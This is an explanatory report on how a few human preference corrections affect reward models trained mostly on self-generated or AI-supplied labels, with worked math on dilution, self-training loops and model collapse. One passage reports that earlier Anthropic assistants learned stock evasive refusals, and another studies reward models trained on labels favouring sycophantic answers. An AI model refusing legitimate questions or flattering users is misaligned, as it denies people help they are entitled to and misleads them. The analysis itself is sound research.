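# How reward models learn from a few human corrections when most of their training data is self-generated

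## What is a reward model, and what counts as a human correction?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number that should be higher for answers people like better. Chatbot developers use these scores to train a second model, the policy, which writes the answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It relies on human judgment because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can look at two answers and pick the better one. Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, says a core reason comparisons work so well as training data is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

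Comparisons take time and money, and researchers have tried to limit their number since the method began. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) aimed to produce behaviour that a person prefers while asking that person as few questions as possible. Using a reward model reduces the need for human judgments because, once trained, it can score any number of new answers without a person present. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked for InstructGPT, an early family of instruction-following models at OpenAI. The team collected human rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

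A further saving is to have a machine supply the preference labels too. Human labels may then make up only a small part of the reward model's training data, and it becomes unclear how much they still affect what the model learns.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. An annotator picks it over Answer B, which vaguely mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff".

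To get from such picks to scores, developers borrow a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, and dividing through by e^r(A) yields the usual form:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

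The margin, r(A) − r(B), equals the predicted log odds that a human labeller will prefer A. Predictions depend only on margins, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. A score of 4 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with another score.

Training then adjusts the model to make the observed human choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for each pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). Suppose the reward model gives the clear answer A a score of 0.5 and the vague answer B a score of 1.5. The margin is −1, so the model's probability for A is 0.27. The loss is 1.31 if the annotator picks A, and 0.31 if the annotator agrees with the model and picks B. The table shows other margins for the same human choice.

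| Margin r(A) − r(B) | Probability that A beats B | Loss when a person picks A |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The loss is large when the model confidently ranks a pair wrongly and close to zero when it confidently ranks the pair correctly. The slope of the loss curve (its gradient) determines how much each pair changes the model during training.

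So far the label has been hard, meaning that it identifies one winner. A soft label gives a probability q that A is better, and the loss becomes −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m), where m is the margin. With a hard label the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas with a soft label it falls until σ(m) = q and then rises. The loss is therefore lowest at a margin of about 1.39 for a label of 0.8, and about 0.41 for a label of 0.6.

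Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation, not a law of nature, and *Lecture 8* of the same course lists where it fails: preferences drift during and after labelling, they depend on framing, they can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and a single number has to represent several qualities. People also disagree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, while their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied the training data 72.4% of the time.

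The policy receives only a score from the reward model. In InstructGPT's last training step, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the score minus β·log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to answer y on prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, because optimising too hard against a reward model produces answers that score well but read badly. Lambert describes a simpler alternative, rejection sampling, in which the policy writes ten to thirty or more answers to each prompt and developers fine-tune it on the highest-scoring ones.

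### Three things "self-generated data" can mean

The phrase "self-generated data" hides a difference that matters a great deal for corrections, namely who supplied the label.

"Self-generated" can mean that the policy wrote the answers and people judged them, as in ordinary RLHF. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine model-written answers per prompt. Lambert reports a common assumption in the field that the best preference data is on-policy, since each model has its own way of writing. On-policy data strictly means data sampled from the current version of the policy, and more loosely from the current family of models. Because all the labels in this setup come from people, a human correction competes only with other human labels.

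"Self-generated" can also mean that the reward model labelled the pairs itself. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) first train a reward model on a seed set of human-labelled pairs. That model then labels a much larger set of unlabelled pairs, marking the answer it rates higher as the winner, which is a hard label. The next round of training uses the seed set together with the new labels. (Their model reads both answers at once and returns a probability, so its log odds take the place of the margin.) He, Wang and colleagues warn that training on all of these labels would produce a model no better than the first, so they keep only those on which the model is at least 80% confident. The warning makes sense given how the loss works. If the model's own probability were used as a soft label, the loss would already be at its minimum and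 training would not change the model. Hard labels do change it, but mostly by widening margins that already favour the same answer.

In the remaining sense, a second language model supplies the labels. A developer shows it both answers, asks which is better, and trains the reward model on its reply.

This report covers the last two cases, self-generated labels and labels from another AI model, because only in these can machine labels counteract human ones. The two cases differ in what happens after a correction. A self-generated label depends on the current state of the reward model. If a correction changes that state enough, the next round of labels may extend the correction to pairs that nobody reviewed. Otherwise, the next round puts the old mistake back into the training data. Labels from another model don't change as the reward model improves, so anyone who wants different labels has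 to change the labelling model or its instructions. But they can contain knowledge that the reward model lacks, which self-generated labels cannot.

Published work does not distinguish between the terms. For example, the best-known paper on AI labels calls its method "self-improvement" even though the labelling model and the reward model are separate.

### How machine labels came to outnumber human ones

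Learning from AI feedback originated in *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harm. They wrote 16 principles in plain language, one of which asked for the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. For each pair of answers, a separate "feedback model" received the conversation, one randomly chosen principle, and the two answers as options (A) and (B). The researchers used the probabilities that the model assigned to the two options as soft labels.

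The resulting training set held 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons on harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons on helpfulness, so AI labels already made up 57% of it. None of the harmlessness labels came from people. Bai and colleagues mention that they could have mixed human and AI labels for harmlessness, but chose not to, to show that the technique worked on its own.

Soft machine labels also gave much better results than hard ones. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before it answered, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the policies trained on them drifted to extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and clamping to between 40% and 60% helped more. Under the formula above, the tighter clamp limits the target margin to 0.41 on any pair, whatever probability the feedback model originally gave.

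Cost explains much of the shift to AI feedback. In *Lecture 7* of his course, Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI label costs less than one cent, a gap of at least a hundredfold. He writes that AI feedback became the default after some early debate, once models of GPT-4's class arrived, because earlier models were not reliable enough to supervise data. He also repeats a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The rule is more folklore than finding, but it gives a reason to worry when humans supply only a small share of the labels. Random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but adding AI labels only reinforces the mistakes that the labelling model makes consistently.

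According to Lambert, the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, and the leading laboratories treat their human data as a competitive advantage. As of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent human datasets released for models are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Buying such data is expensive. Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and he expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. Most experiments on mixing human and machine labels therefore come from academic groups using public data, and it is hard to say how well they reflect practice inside the large companies.

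### What a correction is, and what it can change

A human correction is a human label on a pair that the reward model has judged or would judge. The interesting corrections are those that contradict the model, because training has much less loss to reduce on labels that agree with it, as the table shows.

The simplest human correction is a flipped label. A person finds a pair in the training data with B marked as the winner and changes the label to A. This replaces a wrong label with a right one. A new comparison instead adds a pair, perhaps two answers that the policy wrote last week, and leaves existing labels unchanged. If a developer adds a human vote for A but forgets to delete the machine's hard vote for B on the same pair, the two votes together act like a soft label of 0.5, and the best margin for that pair is zero.

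People can also edit an answer, which makes the edited version the winner and the original the loser. The two share most of their wording, so comparing them narrows down what was wrong. Lambert lists written responses among the richer forms of feedback that developers have explored less because they complicate collection. Another drawback is that the policy did not write the edited answer, so the reward model may learn to recognise the editor's style along with the improvement.

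Some annotation schemes record how strongly a person prefers one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to which answer won before training. Meta used preference strength in training Llama 2's reward model, adding a term to the loss that called for a wider score gap when the preference was strong. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after the gains shrank at scale.

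A human correction in any of these forms can be wrong. Two labellers agree about 73% of the time, so some corrections will replace a correct machine label with a wrong one.

A correction can act at three levels. At the first, it changes how the reward model scores the corrected pair, which is easy to check by scoring the two answers again. This is the weakest result, because a large model can memorise individual pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, a single pass overfit the reward model because each answer appeared in several closely related pairs.

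The second effect is on similar pairs that nobody labelled, and it is the reason for having a reward model. *SuperHF* (2023) cites earlier work in which a reward model made better use of a set of human comparisons than direct training on the preferred answers, because it generalised the human signal to a broader range of text. Testing for this effect requires a held-out set of human-labelled pairs that were not used in training.

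The last thing a correction can change is the policy's behaviour. It does so only through the reward model's scores, so a change in the scores may not change what the policy learns. Suppose a correction narrows the margin between a better and a worse answer from −2 to −0.5, so the reward model still scores the worse answer higher. Under rejection sampling, the worse answer is still selected, and the policy learns the same thing as before. Under reinforcement learning, the correction helps by shrinking the worse answer's advantage, but doesn't remove it.

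Human labels can also change behaviour in ways that no labeller intended. Anthropic's earlier assistants often met sensitive questions with a stock refusal. Bai and colleagues trace this to their own labelling instructions, which asked workers to choose the more harmless answer. Few answers are more harmless than a refusal, so labels that were individually defensible produced an evasive policy. For later tests, the researchers told workers to prefer an answer that engages with the question when both are equally harmless. Policies trained on AI labels were then rated more harmless than those trained on human labels, but the comparison favours them because the human labels were collected under the old instructions.

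## How far does a small batch of corrections move a reward model?

A correction reaches a reward model through training updates, so it makes sense to start with one update on one pair. Let m be the margin in favour of the answer that the person chose. The loss on the pair is −log σ(m), and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is

−(1 − σ(m)) ∇m

where ∇m is the direction of parameter change that raises the margin fastest. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so the parameters move by η(1 − σ(m))∇m, with η a small step size that the developer sets.

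The factor 1 − σ(m) is the probability the model gave to the answer the person rejected. Suppose the model scores A four points above B. If the person also picks A, the label has a weight of 0.018. If the person picks B, the margin in favour of the human choice is −4 and the weight is 0.982. On this pair, a label that contradicts the model therefore has about 55 times the weight of one that confirms it.

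However, the weight has an upper limit. *APLOT* (2025), which adds a required margin to the loss, shows that the weight approaches 1 for a badly misranked pair and 0 once the pair is comfortably ranked. A pair misranked by a margin of 8 therefore gets almost the same weight as one misranked by 4, but its margin has to move twice as far to reach zero. The weight falls quickly once the margin passes zero. If ∇m keeps the same length throughout, raising a margin from 0 to 4 takes nearly twelve times as much training as raising it from −4 to 0, so reversing a ranking takes much less training than making the model confident in the new one.

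The size of an update also depends on the length of ∇m, which has little to do with how wrong the model is. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Distance Distracts* that a reward model turns each answer into a vector and computes the score as a weighted sum of that vector's entries. For those weights, the size of the update is exactly 1 − σ(m) times the distance between the two answers' vectors. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction error, they found that gradients still grew with distance. On RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs, such as a correct program and a copy with one logical error, lay closest together and produced the weakest gradients. Human edits probably produce weak gradients too, because they change little of the wording. Dividing each pair's loss by the distance raised scores on the reasoning category by more than 5%.

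An update changes the margin m′ of a pair that nobody labelled by about η(1 − σ(m)) ∇m′·∇m. The correction carries over to that pair when the two gradients point in similar directions, has almost no effect when they are perpendicular, and does harm when they are opposed.

### What self-generated labels do to the update

Suppose the training data also includes many pairs that the model has labelled itself, using its own probabilities as soft labels. The loss on these pairs is already at its minimum, so its slope with respect to the margin m (σ(m) − q for a soft label q) is zero, and the pairs don't move the model on their own. The second derivative, σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), is positive, so the loss increases if the model moves away from its present margins.

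For a small parameter change δ, the total loss on human and self-generated labels changes by approximately

g_human · δ + ½ δᵀ(H_self + H_human)δ

where g_human is the summed gradient of the human labels, and the two H matrices (Hessians) record how sharply each group's loss curves in every direction. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best step:

δ ≈ −(H_self + H_human)⁻¹ g_human

Self-generated labels appear only in the matrix being inverted, so adding more of them shrinks the step without changing g_human. This dilution happens even though the added labels contain no information about what people want.

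Self-labelled pairs dilute some corrections more than others. H_self is built from the gradients of these pairs, so it resists only parameter changes that would alter their margins. If people correct the model's judgement of medical advice and all the self-labelled pairs are poems, the self-labelled pairs may dilute the corrections only slightly. Dilution is worst when the self-labelled set is large and of the same kind as the corrected pairs, which happens when a developer labels a random sample and leaves the rest to the model.

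### A worked example

The simplest possible reward model has one parameter, the margin between writing style A and writing style B. Suppose it starts at 1.39, which gives A a probability of 0.80. The training set contains 9,900 soft self-labels of 0.80, and 100 human labels that all favour B. At the minimum of the pooled loss the slopes cancel:

9,900 (p − 0.80) + 100 (p − 0) = 0, so p = 0.792

Although a hundred people unanimously contradicted the model, its probability for A fell by less than one percentage point. The human gradient is 100 × 0.80 = 80 and the curvature is 10,000 × 0.16 = 1,600, so the general formula for the step gives an estimated fall in the margin of 80/1,600 = 0.05. The exact fall is 0.049.

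To make the model indifferent, each human label would need a weight w of about 59, the solution to 9,900 × 0.30 = 100w × 0.50. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of self-labelled data.

| Soft self-labels | Human share of labels | Fitted probability of A | Weight per human label needed for 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0.400 | 0.6 |
| 900 | 10% | 0.720 | 5.4 |
| 9,900 | 1% | 0.792 | 59 |
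| 99,900 | 0.1% | 0.799 | 599 |

With hard self-labels, the result is worse. If the model marks A as the outright winner of all 9,900 pairs, the fitted probability that A wins is 0.99, so the model becomes more confident in A than it was before the corrections. The 80% confidence filter of He and colleagues would not help, because all these labels just pass it.

This example is an illustration, and its 1% human share is much lower than in some published experiments. In He and colleagues' runs with Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, self-generated labels never made up more than 57% of the training set. The example also covers a single round with fixed self-labels, and a model that relabels its data after each round behaves differently.

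The starting margin matters as much as the number of labels. If the model had begun at 0.501 instead of 0.80, the same 100 human labels would have been enough to cancel its preference, even against 50,000 soft self-labels. A few votes can also change the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a linear approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed them and refitted the ranking exactly. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model came first. This is a worst case, because they deliberately removed the most influential votes, and the ranking has only one parameter per chatbot. But it shows that a few labels can matter wherever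 two scores are close.

The one-parameter example is also limited because a neural reward model has billions of parameters. If we give the toy model one extra parameter for each corrected pair, the margin on pair i becomes s + cᵢ, where s is the general preference for style A and cᵢ applies only to that pair. Training can then fit the 100 human labels by making each cᵢ strongly negative, and fit the 9,900 self-labels by leaving s at 1.39. The loss on the corrections falls almost to zero, but the model scores any new pair exactly as it did before.

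Large networks are not built like this, but they can also memorise pairs. Soft self-labels on similar pairs make memorising more likely, because they penalise any change that would generalise the correction. A developer who tests only the corrected pairs could therefore see complete success even when the formula for the shared parameter predicts almost no movement.

### Certainty that nobody earned

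Robotics researchers have studied corrections for longer, and their work gives another way to understand dilution. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley (2018) consider a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee while its user pushes it away from a laptop. The corrected path and the original path form a preference pair, much like an edited answer and its original. The standard method at the time changed the robot's estimate of the user's preferences by a learning rate times the difference between the two paths' features. It did not track the uncertainty of that estimate. If a table stands next to the laptop, a robot using this method learns to avoid both, although the user may not mind the table.

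Losey and O'Malley replace the learning rate with the gain of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity through noisy observations. With a single unknown that doesn't change over time, the gain is

K = P / (P + N)

where P is the variance of the current estimate and N is the variance of the noise in a correction. After each observation P shrinks to (1 − K)P. A learner that is more certain of its estimate therefore moves less when someone corrects it, which is reasonable if it earned its certainty from people.

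Suppose P and N both start at 1, so the first human correction would have a gain of 1/2. Before it arrives, the filter processes 99 self-labels as though they were human corrections. Each agrees perfectly with the current estimate, so the estimate doesn't move, but together they reduce P to 1/100. The gain for the human correction is then 1/101, so it moves the estimate about one-fiftieth as far as it would have, though the self-labels added no information. P has the same role here as the inverse Hessian in the formula for the step, and both calculations describe the same mistake.

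In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) use Bayes' rule to write the probability of a set of preferences as proportional to the prior multiplied by one factor for each kind of human feedback. Multiplying is valid only if the pieces of feedback are independent once the person's true preferences are known. A self-label is not independent because the model computed it from evidence it had already counted, so including a factor for it counts that evidence twice. Labels from a different AI model can be real evidence, but they are not independent of one another either.

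The full version of the filter also allows for preferences that drift between corrections, by adding a little variance to P at each step. In the example above, a drift variance of 0.01 per step would keep the gain from falling below about 0.095, however many self-labels came in. This would be a crude defence, because the learner would still be using its own labels as evidence.

The experiments behind this work are modest. Losey and O'Malley tested the filter with simulated users who corrected one point on the robot's path at a time, and found that it learned faster than a fixed rule whose learning rate matched the filter's average gain. Mehta and Losey later trained neural reward models and ran a study with human participants. Neither paper mixed human corrections with self-generated ones, so only the mathematics supports the argument about false certainty.

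### Measuring the pull of a single label

Developers would like to know which labels moved a trained reward model, without retraining it once for every label. Influence functions, which come from the statistics of the 1970s, offer an estimate. Imagine giving training pair i slightly more weight and refitting the model. The rate at which some quantity f then changes is

I(i) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the pair and H is the Hessian of the whole training loss. This has the same structure as the dilution formula: one label's gradient, held back by the curvature that all the labels create. If f is the loss on a held-out human set, a positive value means that the label makes the model worse.

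The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, which large networks don't have. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared influence-function estimates with the actual effect of deleting single training examples and retraining. For a small network that classified handwritten digits, the estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with the effect of retraining from scratch, and 0.22 with the effect of retraining from the current parameters. They had a correlation of 0.98 with the effect of removing the example while penalising any change in the model's other predictions and in its parameters.

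Bae and colleagues note that, for the usual losses, penalising changed predictions is equivalent to replacing the original training labels with soft labels from the model itself. A dataset that consists mostly of soft self-labels already has such labels, so influence functions should suit heavily self-labelled reward models better than ordinary ones, although Bae and colleagues did not test reward models. They also found that the error in influence estimates rises sharply as more examples are removed at once, so estimates for single labels may not add up to the effect of a large batch.

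*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the revised version to large language models, partly because it remains well defined when training stops early. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still reports that the original version performs poorly in practice.

### Influence functions applied to human feedback

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward models in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3-8B on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness data, after planting errors in the labels. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in one dataset to favour longer answers, and 4.17% in another to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They then estimated how much each training label raised the loss on held-out pairs in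 which people had preferred the shorter or the less sycophantic answer.

A randomly chosen planted error scored worse than a randomly chosen untouched label 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy. For detectors based on the model's uncertainty, or on how far a training pair lay from the held-out pairs, the figure was about 60%. About 50 held-out pairs were enough for length and 100 for sycophancy, and adding more helped little. But the held-out pairs had to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took them from another dataset, the figure for length fell from 80% to 62%.

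The method also found errors that nobody had planted. Four annotators, two of whom also wrote the paper, judged pairs from the original data without seeing the existing labels. They disagreed with 47 of the 100 labels that the method ranked as most harmful using the length test, and with 13 of 100 random ones. For sycophancy, the counts were 55 and 33.

Finding bad labels is useful only if fixing them changes the model. Min and colleagues flipped the labels with the most harmful scores, retrained the reward model, and measured its accuracy on four held-out sets. They flipped batches of labels equal to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the number of planted errors.

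| Training labels | Shorter answer preferred (2,629 pairs) | Longer answer preferred (3,492) | Less sycophantic preferred (171) | More sycophantic preferred (150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With planted errors | 49.9% | 44.9% | 55.6% | 74.0% |
| Half as many flipped | 54.5% | 42.8% | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| Equal number flipped | 59.4% | 40.8% | 62.0% | 69.3% |
| One and a half times as many flipped | 64.1% | 38.1% | 71.9% | 68.0% |
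| Original labels, no planted errors | 58.5% | 41.8% | 62.6% | 74.0% |

In the length experiment, flipping 1% of the training labels raised accuracy by about 1.4 points on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, and this rate held for all three batches. So a few hundred corrections among 15,000 labels can noticeably change a reward model of this size. However, these were the labels with the highest estimated influence, and correcting labels at random would presumably change the model less. Flipping labels also has more effect than adding new comparisons, which leaves the machine's wrong labels in the training data.

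There are good reasons to discount the size of the gains. Min and colleagues used the same held-out pairs to choose which labels to flip and to score the result. No person checked the flips, and the survey of the original data suggests that many of them replaced a correct label. When the two length sets are weighted by size, overall accuracy is 47% before the flips and 49% after the largest batch, which is no better than guessing. The model trained on the original labels also scores 49%. The flips changed the model's length preference, but it is hard to say they produced a better reward model. The sycophancy results are more convincing, with overall accuracy rising from 64% to 70%, though on only 321 pairs.

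In another experiment, Min and colleagues measured the quality of the labels separately from that of the reward model trained on them. They simulated an expert with 432 labelled pairs and a non-expert with 8,218. Both judged answers by a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and they agreed on about 73% of labels. The researchers used influence scores computed on the expert's pairs to identify which of the non-expert's labels helped and which hurt, then revised the non-expert's weights accordingly. Agreement with the expert rose by 15.8 points, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2. Even when a small set of good judgements improves thousands of other labels, the reward model may improve much less.

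Newer work uses such estimates to train reward models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how giving each training pair more weight would change the loss on each part of a benchmark. It then uses these estimates to calculate the weights that should remove a chosen bias, and retrains the reward model with them. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also weights individual preference pairs, because such data is noisy and often comes from AI judges.

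## What happens to a correction when the model keeps labelling its own data?

In the example of 9,900 self-labels and 100 corrections, the model labelled its data only once. In self-training, the developer repeats that step by refitting the model, using it to label the pool again, and training on the new labels. A small shift in the first round can then grow or disappear, depending on the kind of labels the model produces and whether the corrections stay in the training set.

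### One hundred corrections over many rounds

The model still has one parameter and initially gives style A a probability of 0.80. All 100 human labels still favour style B. We assume that every pair offers the same choice between A and B, that the model relabels all 9,900 pairs at the start of each round, and that training always reaches the minimum of the loss.

Suppose the self-labels are soft and the corrections stay in every round. If p(t) is the probability of A after round t, the slopes cancel when

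9,900 (p(t+1) − p(t)) + 100 (p(t+1) − 0) = 0, so p(t+1) = 0.99 p(t)

and therefore p(t) = 0.80 × 0.99^t. The first round still moves the model only to 0.792. But the next self-labels then say 0.792 instead of 0.80, and the same 100 corrections pull the model down from there. The probability of A drops below 0.5 at round 47 and keeps falling towards zero.

If the developer uses the corrections in one round and then drops them, the probability stays at 0.792, because soft self-labels reproduce the model's current estimate and training on them doesn't change it.

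Hard self-labels still push the probability of A to 0.99 in the first round. In the next round the model still ranks A first everywhere, so it produces the same labels and the probability returns to 0.99. The corrections are included in every round, but their effect doesn't accumulate. This lock-in ends only if each correction has a weight above 99. At a weight of 100, the probability falls to 0.497. All 9,900 self-labels then switch to B in the next round and reinforce the correction from then on, so the probability of A goes to zero.

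| Human share of labels | Soft self-labels: rounds until A falls below 0.50 | Hard self-labels: fitted probability of A | Hard self-labels: weight each correction must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 1% | 47 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 470 | 0.999 | 999 |

The soft-label column overstates how well corrections work in practice. Developers rarely run that many rounds. He et al. ran three, which at a 1% human share would lower the probability of A only to 0.776. Human labellers also disagree with each other. If 73 of the 100 human labels favoured B and 27 favoured A, the probability of A would settle at 0.27 and would take 84 rounds to fall below 0.5. And if a large network memorises the 100 corrected pairs, its self-labels on the other pairs stay at 0.80.

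Even when the decline runs its full course, the self-labels only end up repeating whatever proportion the 100 human labels contained, including any mistakes.

### Confirmation bias

When a model trains on its own wrong labels and becomes more confident in them, researchers call this confirmation bias. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) treats this as a risk, along with the related risk that a fixed cut-off between good and bad answers goes out of date as reward values shift during training. The method therefore re-estimates the cut-off as training proceeds and smooths it over time. *GRAM-R²* (2025), which trains reward models to write out reasons for their judgements, calls the spread of labelling errors a principal challenge of self-training because these errors can make the model worse over successive rounds. It filters out unreliable labels and poor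 reasons.

A confidence filter also allows self-training to change some rankings. Training on all of the model's own hard labels mostly widens existing margins, but dropping the uncertain pairs leaves their rankings free to change. Suppose a model has learned from the seed set to prefer correct answers, and the correct answers in its confident pairs also tend to state their units. Retraining on those pairs makes the model give some weight to stated units, which can decide other pairs where the old model's preference was close to 0.5. If stating units is associated with better answers, the model has learned something useful that nobody labelled. But if the confident winners also happen to be longer, the model learns to favour length in the same way, and a confidence threshold cannot separate the two cases.

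Filtering by confidence also works against human corrections. The filter keeps the labels that most need correcting, which are those the model gets wrong with high confidence. It discards the uncertain pairs, which a few human votes could have settled. As the model becomes more confident, more of its labels pass the threshold, so the human share of the training data falls. In He and colleagues' runs with Gemma-2B, the self-generated share rose from 43.5% in the first round to its peak of 57% in the second.

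Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal account of when such a loop reinforces errors. Their model answers a question m times and takes its most common answer as the label. Every answer that agrees with the majority becomes a winner, and every other answer becomes a loser. In the simplest case there are two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability ρ. If ρ is below one half by an amount γ, then

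P(the majority is wrong) ≥ 1 − exp(−2mγ²)

If the model is right 30% of the time, 33 samples produce a wrong label with a probability of at least 93%, and 65 samples raise that to more than 99%. Taking more samples makes the label more stable, which in this case makes it more likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can generally identify such errors without outside supervision, because a wrong answer with a large majority looks just like a right one. Their method addresses only errors from chance variation in the sample.

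### A theorem about self-rewarding models

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful theory of a language model that acts as its own reward model. In each round, the model produces n examples, each with two answers to a prompt. The reward for answer y to prompt x is its log-probability under the model, log π(y|x). Training then fits a new model to the difference in reward between the two answers in each example, with a penalty for moving far from the current model.

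Let y* be the answer that the model considers most likely on a given prompt. After T rounds, with high probability,

P[π_T(y*|x) ≤ 1 − δ] ≲ 1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. On the right, κ₀ is the average of 1/π₀(y*|x) across prompts, so it is large if the starting model gives its most likely answers low probability. The constant c is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The symbol ≲ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The error therefore shrinks as 1/√n, and the term that depends on the starting model decays exponentially with the number of rounds.

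The theorem does not show that human influence also decays exponentially, even though human labels could enter this loop only through the starting model. κ₀ measures how concentrated the starting model was, and two models that favour opposite answers can have the same κ₀. "Error" in this theorem means a lack of confidence, so a model that puts all its probability on a wrong answer has an error of zero. Neither a human label nor a correct answer appears in the bound. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim at an external true preference. They also call the result a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, which the bound does not support.

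The exponential decay also helps less than it appears to. The minimum c covers every round, including the starting model, so κ₀ can never exceed 1/c. After even one round, the term with κ₀ is therefore no larger than the constant term beside it, and all further rounds together can at most halve the bound as stated.

Without sampling error, the ideal training step raises each of the model's current probabilities to a power greater than one, then rescales them to add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) studies distributions of this kind. With a power of 2, an answer that starts at 0.80 against a single rival at 0.20 rises to 0.94 after one round and 0.996 after two. A larger power makes it rise faster. Because the operation preserves the order of the answers, the most probable answer at the start is still the most probable after a hundred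 rounds.

If human corrections had lowered the starting probability from 0.80 to 0.792, it would reach 0.995 after two rounds instead of 0.996. If they had lowered it from 0.51 to 0.49, the same rule would push the probability towards zero. In this loop, corrections have a lasting effect only when they change which answer ranks first, not just the strength of the preference.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider range of rewards that a model computes from its own output. Although these rewards are designed differently, they all sharpen the model's initial distribution. Sharpening helps when the answers the model is more confident in tend to be correct. Otherwise, it systematically reinforces errors.

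### What research on model collapse adds

Generative models can also train on text or images that earlier models produced, and researchers call the resulting decline in quality model collapse. Research results seem to conflict on how much a small share of original data can help.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained sequences of small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so "real" data here means original data, not human data. Test loss rose over the generations when each model's output replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data. Wholly synthetic sets that grew at the same rate still made the models worse, though more slowly than replacement did, so size alone did not explain the difference.

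They explain the difference with linear regression. If data is replaced, the error after n rounds is n times that of the first model. If data accumulates, it is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times that of the first model, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The noise from round i has a weight of only 1/i in the fit, and squaring the error turns this into 1/i². By round 100 the original data makes up 1% of the pool, the same as the human share in the worked example, yet the error is only 1.63 times what it was at the start.

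Later work mostly supports this. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound to other statistical models. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that the error under accumulation eventually rises with every round, but towards a limit of no more than 2.64 times its initial value. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) considers the case where new real data keeps arriving unmarked among the generated data, and argues that this can prevent collapse even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

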